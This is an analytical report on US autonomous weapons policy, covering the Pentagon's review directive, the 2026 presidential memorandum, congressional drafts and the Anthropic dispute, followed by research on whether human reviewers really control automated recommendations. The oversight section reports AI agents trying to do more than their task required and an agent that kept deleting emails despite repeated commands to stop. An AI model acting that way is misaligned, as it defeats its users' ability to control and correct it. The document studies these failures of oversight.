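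If the Army put the drone on an uncrewed boat to attack enemy craft that threatened the boat, and let someone on shore call off an attack, the drone would probably qualify for the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. No senior official would then have to review it, even though its software might be nearly as hard to get right as before.

### Later changes and urgent needs

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. If the Army wanted its approved launcher-hunting drone to attack supply trucks as well, it would probably need new approval. The 2012 version of the directive lacked this rule, which Scharre considers particularly consequential.

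The test is whether the changed weapon differs substantially from what the officials approved, not from its previous version. Twenty small software updates that together make a very different weapon should therefore trigger a new review, even if none would do so alone. But someone has to make that comparison, and the directive does not say how large a difference is "substantial". A broad original approval would also leave more room for change, which gives the Army a reason to ask at the start for permission to attack a broad category of targets, such as "military vehicles".

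The deputy secretary of defense can waive both rounds of approval in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 directive listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 version lists four, joined by "or", so one of them can apparently ask alone. The 2012 version also barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, though another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

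Scharre describes the waiver clause as in effect an escape from the whole approval process. A weapon with a waiver must still meet the testing requirements and the standard of human judgment. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver can last. A military at war may have good reason not to wait for two reviews of a weapon that could save its soldiers, but war is also when it will most want to use autonomous weapons. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

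### Able to act alone

Some weapons that could operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because the military chooses to use them that way. Tan discusses the Altius drones made by the US defence company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. On that account, design choices and operating procedures keep a human in control of a drone that could otherwise operate without one.

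The directive allows this because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. This is sensible because many ordinary homing missiles would hit whatever their sensors found if someone fired them without first identifying a target, so a test based only on technical ability would cover far too many weapons.

The disadvantage is that a change in procedure or a small software change may make such a weapon autonomous. Commanders cannot make that change without the senior approval required for autonomous weapons. The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box to a form, so that someone at least has to ask whether the weapon needs review. These safeguards depend on the military policing itself, and a soldier whose drone loses its signal in battle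 has a strong reason to let it continue on its own.

The directive's 2012 version exempted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from senior review only if their design prevented them from selecting new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version has no such condition. A drone intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would still need senior approval unless another exemption applied, because it would have an autonomous mode. A drone that might do so unintentionally is now covered by the directive's general duty to minimise failures.

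### Software that picks targets for other weapons

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a surveillance drone, even one that flies itself and takes the pictures used to choose bombing targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive also leaves out software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to commanders. They think the Pentagon has paid too little attention to such software because it assumes that a person still decides.

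Suppose a program finds a missile launcher in satellite images, chooses the best of forty drones to attack it and sends the coordinates to a soldier for approval. The drone is semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected the target. The program doesn't fire anything, so the Pentagon can treat it as a tool that isn't a weapon. The directive doesn't require a senior official to review the drone or the program, even if the soldier approves every target within seconds.

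*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that any software agent that can select and engage targets on its own should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets. Software that takes in data from many sensors, assigns targets and decides when to strike could soon do that without an operator, using drones or missiles.

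Software already coordinates much of the fighting in Ukraine, where a system called Delta combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its own intelligence and targeting system, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme. CSIS urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now and doesn't want to slow any of this work down. It also wants a definition that covers the software that will matter most.

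The argument is convincing for software that gives the final order to attack. If the Pentagon removed the soldier from the example above, the program and the drones together would do what the directive describes, and it would be odd for them to avoid review because they are called two systems. But CSIS says its approach would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only ranks intelligence reports, and three senior officials cannot review every such program.

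Even under the definition CSIS proposes, software whose recommendations a person approves would not be autonomous. At most it would be semi-autonomous, a category that already includes weapons that suggest targets to operators and rank the ones selected. It would then have to meet the directive's testing requirements but would not need senior approval.

Testing alone could still be useful, but testing a missile would not reveal bad data about its target. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not attribute the mistake to AI, but bad data could cause a targeting program to make a similar mistake.

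It is also unclear how the directive classifies "agentic warfare". Tan uses this term, from the company Scale AI, for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. He wants the Pentagon to clarify where such agents belong by updating its definitions, without rewriting the whole directive.

### The critics and the drafters

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. The group wants to ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither, though it requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons that target people. Those officials may approve such a weapon, or the deputy secretary may waive the review. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so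 it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

Horowitz replies that the law of war already applies to every weapon. If the military could not use an autonomous weapon lawfully, the weapon would fail its legal review. He expects the military to find autonomy easiest to justify against ships and aircraft, and much harder against individual people, because software would have to judge who is a combatant. His forecast is plausible, but the directive does not make it a rule. If the software improves, future officials could approve weapons that current officials would reject.

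The two sides also disagree about the word "control", which the 2023 version drops in several places. Human Rights Watch prefers it because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the mental act of judging. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department removed the word for technical accuracy and to keep the focus on judgment. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" suggests more supervision than even many ordinary guided weapons receive. He is right about existing missiles, but software has far less to decide when a missile flies for a few minutes towards a chosen ship than when a drone searches for hours.

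The directive's new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so it covers at least the worst accidental harm to nearby civilians. Human Rights Watch worries that the definition covers only attacks on the wrong target and not this kind of harm, but that criticism seems weaker than the others.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision may make autonomous weapons easier to develop, since project managers now know what they have to do to get approval. Horowitz would presumably count that as a success, because he wrote that fear of imaginary restrictions was holding the military back.

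### Has any weapon been through the review?

Nobody outside the government knows how strictly officials apply the review process, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required senior review under it. This may be because the weapons in use were all semi-autonomous or defensive, and the more ambitious projects were still experiments.

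The Pentagon has since become less open. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes repeated attempts in 2023 to find out whether any weapon had been through the new process. A spokesperson would not comment on particular weapons. At a conference that August, a senior official said the department had started the process but the details were classified.

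The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed developing any lethal autonomous weapons. Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to defend, because an enemy who knew how the launcher-hunting drone recognised its targets could build decoys. Secrecy about how many weapons officials had approved, rejected or excused from review seems harder to defend, because an enemy would probably learn little from those numbers.

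## Who outside the Pentagon can insist on human judgment over force?

Congress could insist on human judgment by statute, but by early December 2026 it had mostly required the Pentagon only to report on its autonomous weapons. The President can have the Pentagon rewrite Directive 3000.09, and in June 2026 he ordered an update as part of a push to adopt AI faster. AI companies can refuse to let the military use their models in certain ways, though the Pentagon blacklisted one that refused. Governments agreed in November 2026 to draft international rules but did not decide whether they would be binding.

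### The President's order

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The department had rewritten the directive only once since 2012. CSIS notes that the stated reason for the yearly review is how quickly AI's capabilities are changing.

Most of the memorandum is about speed. It requires national security agencies to get the newest commercial models without delay and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An officer waiting for a drone might well see two rounds of senior approval as such a barrier, and the memorandum lets the secretary decide whether they are necessary.

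The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. But it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The updated directive must "respect the chain of command", and AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The Army's launcher-hunting drone could meet both requirements if an officer authorised the mission, studied what the drone hit and had the software corrected before the next flight. The secretary may keep the directive's standard of human judgment, but the memorandum does not require him to.

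The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. This criticism seems harsh on the testing requirements but fair about enforcement, since the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

A president can also easily undo a predecessor's limits. In a single sentence, NSPM-11 rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same commitment, and there is no sign that Trump wanted to automate a nuclear launch.

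A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the update. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on software's targeting recommendations. He also warned that if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the weapon into killing them. This is a good argument for a military audience because it ties testing to American power as well as ethics. But one senator cannot compel an answer. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were meanwhile hurrying to meet the deadline.

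The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but no updated directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. The memorandum's classified annex was due at the same time, and some of the new rules may be secret.

The yearly review could improve the directive, since AI changes so quickly that a rule written in 2023 is already dated. But it also gives officials a regular chance to loosen the directive slightly. An exemption that would cause an outcry in a complete rewrite might attract little attention as one of several annual edits.

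### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The next year's act added an annual report. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* reproduces the provision, which requires the Pentagon to list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused or excused from review, and those still under review. The first report was due on 31 December 2025. The committees should learn much from the lists that the department has not told the public. The main report must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex, and the provision does not require anyone to publish the report.

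AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to explain each waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. Congress put this duty in the permanent military code, whereas the annual reports end in 2029. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not escape it by renaming the policy.

But all these duties depend on what the directive says. If the update exempted the launcher-hunting drone from senior review, officials would have no approval to list and no waiver to report. The committees would receive notice that the directive had changed, but perhaps nothing about the drone. They would have to work out which weapons the exemption covered before deciding whether to object.

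### The drafts for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the committee finished on 10 June. It would write the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a secretary could no longer remove them with an edit. It would also require that covered systems have:

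- a way for human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people controlling them;
- records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The records may be the most useful item on the list. If the drone hit a fuel truck, investigators could use them to check what the software had misidentified as a launcher, which would help reviewers decide whether to let the drone fly again. The fail-safe is harder to put into practice. A strict reading might rule out any drone that nobody can contact after launch, but one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy is that jamming can cut off contact.

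The draft also requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility is easier to preserve than control, because a commander can be held responsible for an attack without having had any say in which vehicle the drone targeted. Australia's disability agency can similarly make its chief executive responsible for a computer program's output.

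The committee largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, just as the Pentagon was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office might have to limit its testing to a few weapons or test many of them badly.

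The text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. That support matters because a rule that only one party wants may not survive the next change of majority. Other Democrats had proposed their own limits. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than some of these bills.

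The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its approach to AI was less detailed than the Senate's. An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate committee also wants an incident repository, which would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Some form of incident reporting therefore looked easier to agree on than the Senate's detailed requirements for human control.

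Congress had not finalized the act by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong limits. There was still no final version by early December, so the Senate committee's requirements remained proposals.

Without waiting for Congress to finish, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials must confer with Congress by 31 December about the powers they want. If Congress passes nothing, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute, but the department evidently thinks it can do some of the work under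 existing law.

Congress can still refuse to fund a weapon or attach conditions to the money, which is probably the strongest power anyone outside the executive branch has over autonomous weapons. To use it, Congress must pass legislation that the President will sign, or override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between legislators and the Pentagon, so Congress cannot count on the department to volunteer the information it needs.

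### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

The only absolute ban in the Senate committee's draft would prevent the military from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. President Biden and China's Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2025 defense act also states a policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statutory ban would be much harder for a later president to drop.

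Hardly anyone defends automating the decision, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a case for it in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They worried that new missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond to an attack, and suggested an automated system that would guarantee retaliation. An enemy who knew about the system would have less reason to strike first.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was wrong, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An automated system might have made the same judgment, but only if its designers had anticipated that kind of error. A mistake could kill millions of people, which is a good reason for a flat ban on automated launch decisions, even if software is usually more accurate than a tired officer.

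The ban would not cover much of what leads up to a launch. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Suppose software reports an incoming attack, ranks the possible responses and recommends one, and the president has six minutes to choose. A person would make the decision, as the ban requires, but would have little chance to question the information behind it.

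### People harmed by a weapon

Even if Congress required human judgment by statute, people harmed by a weapon would probably struggle to enforce the requirement. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser equipped with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies involved in making Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The statute that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court reasoned that suits against the manufacturers would interfere with the policy behind that exclusion.

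Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), American soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service either. Victims of the friendly fire that worries Gallego could therefore seldom ask a court whether anyone had exercised enough judgment. One reason for this limit is that commanders who expected lawsuits might hesitate in battle. But it leaves enforcement largely to the military's own discipline and to Congress.

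### Anthropic's two conditions

The AI company Anthropic got its dispute with the Pentagon into court. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

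Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets without people, but he did not rule out such weapons forever. The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use Claude for such weapons, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits.

The Pentagon has a fair point about authority. Nobody elected Anthropic, and an army would be hard to run if each supplier wrote its own rules of engagement. Contract limits could also lead to repeated disputes over which weapons count as autonomous. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law barely addresses autonomous weapons. Until Congress acts, the department largely decides which uses of autonomy are lawful, through a directive it can rewrite.

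The talks failed on 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts. The formal designation followed in March. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented coercion of a prominent US technology company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. According to the terms it published, the military may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This may exclude little, because the department's 2023 directive does not require human control of each attack. OpenAI also said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. If that is right, the directive might still limit the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's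 models even after an update loosens it for everyone else.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

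The two decisions concern different statutes, so both could survive. Neither requires the military to keep a person in control of anything. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only stop the government from punishing the company for its views. The Pentagon could still use a competitor's model instead of Claude. The appeals court's reasoning also creates a risk for other suppliers, because any company that trains and updates a model can influence it.

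### Companies that can switch a system off

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, turned the Pentagon's objection into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this with contract clauses "or other means", such as keeping a copy of the model on government computers.

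Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

No commander would want a supplier to be able to shut down a targeting system during a battle. Requiring approval for changes is sensible for the same reason, and it fits the directive's requirement to retest weapons after some changes. But it could delay fixes. If the company that makes the drone's software discovered that the software confused ambulances with launchers, it could warn the Pentagon but could not send out a correction without approval.

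The policy is less clear about restrictions already built into a model. A company might train its model to refuse to select human targets, and disclose this before the sale. The company could not then disable anything remotely, but the model would still prevent some uses. An agency could treat the refusal as a known limitation of the product or as a forbidden way to "prevent use". Since the memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, they could usually avoid the question by choosing a model that does not refuse.

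A supplier's conditions last only as long as the government needs that supplier. They can still be useful for a while, because an engineer who has tested a model may know about failures unknown to officials, and a public refusal can alert legislators to them. But a company could also abandon its conditions to win a contract, and voters could not make it keep those conditions.

### The talks in Geneva

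An international treaty could bind both the United States and its rivals, which would answer the argument that American restraint only helps the enemy. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

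Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026), experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. That is the most important question, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

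In 1995 the Convention's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because the major powers expect to rely on them, and navies already use defensive ones such as the Phalanx. Inspectors would also find it difficult to verify a rule about human judgment, since a software setting might determine whether a drone waits for an operator's choice or selects its own target.

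Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere and accept that some powers will stay out. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against. Campaigners followed this route with anti-personnel landmines, which most of the world's governments banned in 1997. The United States never joined, but the ban made landmines harder to defend politically, even for countries outside it.

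The landmine ban also shows how a treaty can weaken. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. They had to leave openly and wait six months for the withdrawal to take effect, which is more demanding than editing a Pentagon directive. But governments under threat may still give up a limit on weapons when it starts to put them at a disadvantage.

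The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the experts in Geneva take their full two years, they will finish more than a year later, in November 2028.

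## Do human reviewers really control automated recommendations?

Human reviewers control automated recommendations only some of the time. In experiments, people accept some wrong advice and reject a lot of correct advice, and they are more likely to accept advice that matches what they already think. People who supervise AI agents miss many errors unless something draws their attention to them. How often officials override a program is weak evidence of whether they control it.

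Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the AI Act and the Pentagon's directive all rely in some way on a person who can overrule the system. Most of the evidence on whether that person makes a difference comes from laboratory studies, with a little from police stations and courts.

### What oversight policies assume

The 41 oversight policies that Green surveyed differ in what they require. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

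Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Requiring meaningful review may not help much. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Automation bias also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

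Green cites *State v. Loomis* (2016) as one example of oversight lending legitimacy to doubtful software. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consider its scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because judges have no reason to look at a score that is not allowed to change a sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply.

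The person in charge of the software can also take the blame for its errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigation was sloppy, but his department had also chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

Green is convincing about blame, but his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms has exceptions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the scores that were wrong. The staff also knew what the caller had said, so they could judge the score against other information.

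### Professionals who did not correct a biased program

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, the professionals chose which one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

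About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two programs about equally. Even when a program clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. But the discriminatory program still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who saw its recommendations favoured men. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

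People often ignored the programs, which doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. The results still cast doubt on the AI Act's oversight rules, because the overseers had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew about the program's bias, could see how it graded each characteristic, and could reject any recommendation. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

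The professionals earned only about €4 to €6 on average, so a real lender might take more care. But a real lender also answers to an employer, and in interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

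### Agreeing with advice that fits

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or the second, which had 904.

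The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more alert to this kind of bias.

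Dutch police officers behaved similarly when Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, showed them recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers can catch a bad recommendation if their own judgment is sound, but software can do little to correct their prejudices if they only follow recommendations that match what they already think. In the same way, a rater who already doubts a veteran's claim may be the least likely to question a recommendation to refuse it.

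### Friend or enemy?

Michael Horowitz, who has defended the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn ran the best-known military experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

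People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving the AI's advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

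A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes changes to a right answer from changes to a wrong one. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

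Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of all the trials analysed. Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as trusting a machine too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

West Point cadets may have done better than the civilians because they are taught about AI and military decisions. The experiment cannot prove this, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI. A classroom exercise also doesn't show how an officer would behave after 14 hours on duty.

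### Checking the work of AI agents

In the experiments above, people judged one recommendation at a time, often within seconds. An AI agent may take dozens of steps and return finished work, which is much harder to check.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two, the researchers had planted an error that the check did not detect, such as breaking a rule in the instructions. They told participants beforehand that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

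Participants readily spotted the errors that the check flagged, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors that it did not flag, or about 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the hidden error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

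A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came straight after a task with a failed check. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Eleven tasks are too few to show how fast vigilance fades, but the pattern is worrying for an office where the software is usually right.

Asking for permission at each step also has weaknesses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which agents sometimes tried to do more than their task required. With a human in the loop, participants approved 96 (40%) of the 238 overreaching actions that the system asked them about. In the first 94 valid responses, permission rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human in the loop did.

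Better displays may not make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked an agent's work. They missed small but important errors when reading a long list of its steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who looked only at speed and confidence would probably overestimate how much the display had helped.

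*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, so people have to supervise the agent while it works. Live supervision is sensible if the agent can do something irreversible, but the supervisor needs a working way to interrupt it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that an agent may return control to its user only after it has acted. The paper cites an OpenClaw agent that began deleting emails in bulk from a Gmail inbox and kept going despite repeated commands to stop.

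### Police who agree 95% of the time

Officials deciding real cases may behave differently from people in experiments. In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. An officer asks her a fixed series of questions and enters the answers, and the program produces a score that affects how much protection she gets. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a woman at "extreme" risk has police protection around the clock.

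Spanish police train officers to overrule VioGén's domestic violence risk score if the evidence calls for it, but officers accept the score about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). About 8% of women whom the program rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

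Officers may agree with the program so often because it usually seems right to them, rather than because they have stopped thinking. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* compares its accuracy to that of a good cancer screening test and quotes a criminologist who considers it among the best tools available. If the program puts most women in the lower categories, many of the killings will involve low scores even if it ranks women by risk fairly well.

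They may also agree because disagreeing is risky. If an officer lowers a score and the woman is later killed, the officer will have to explain the change, while one who accepted the score can say they followed the program. The 95% figure is consistent with either explanation or both. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

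### Why the override rate says so little

An override rate combines three things: how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many correct recommendations the reviewer overturns. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Then:

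override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An agency that knows only the override rate still has three unknowns. Suppose three raters each review 1,000 disability ratings recommended by software and override 50. For simplicity, assume that overriding a wrong rating always corrects it.

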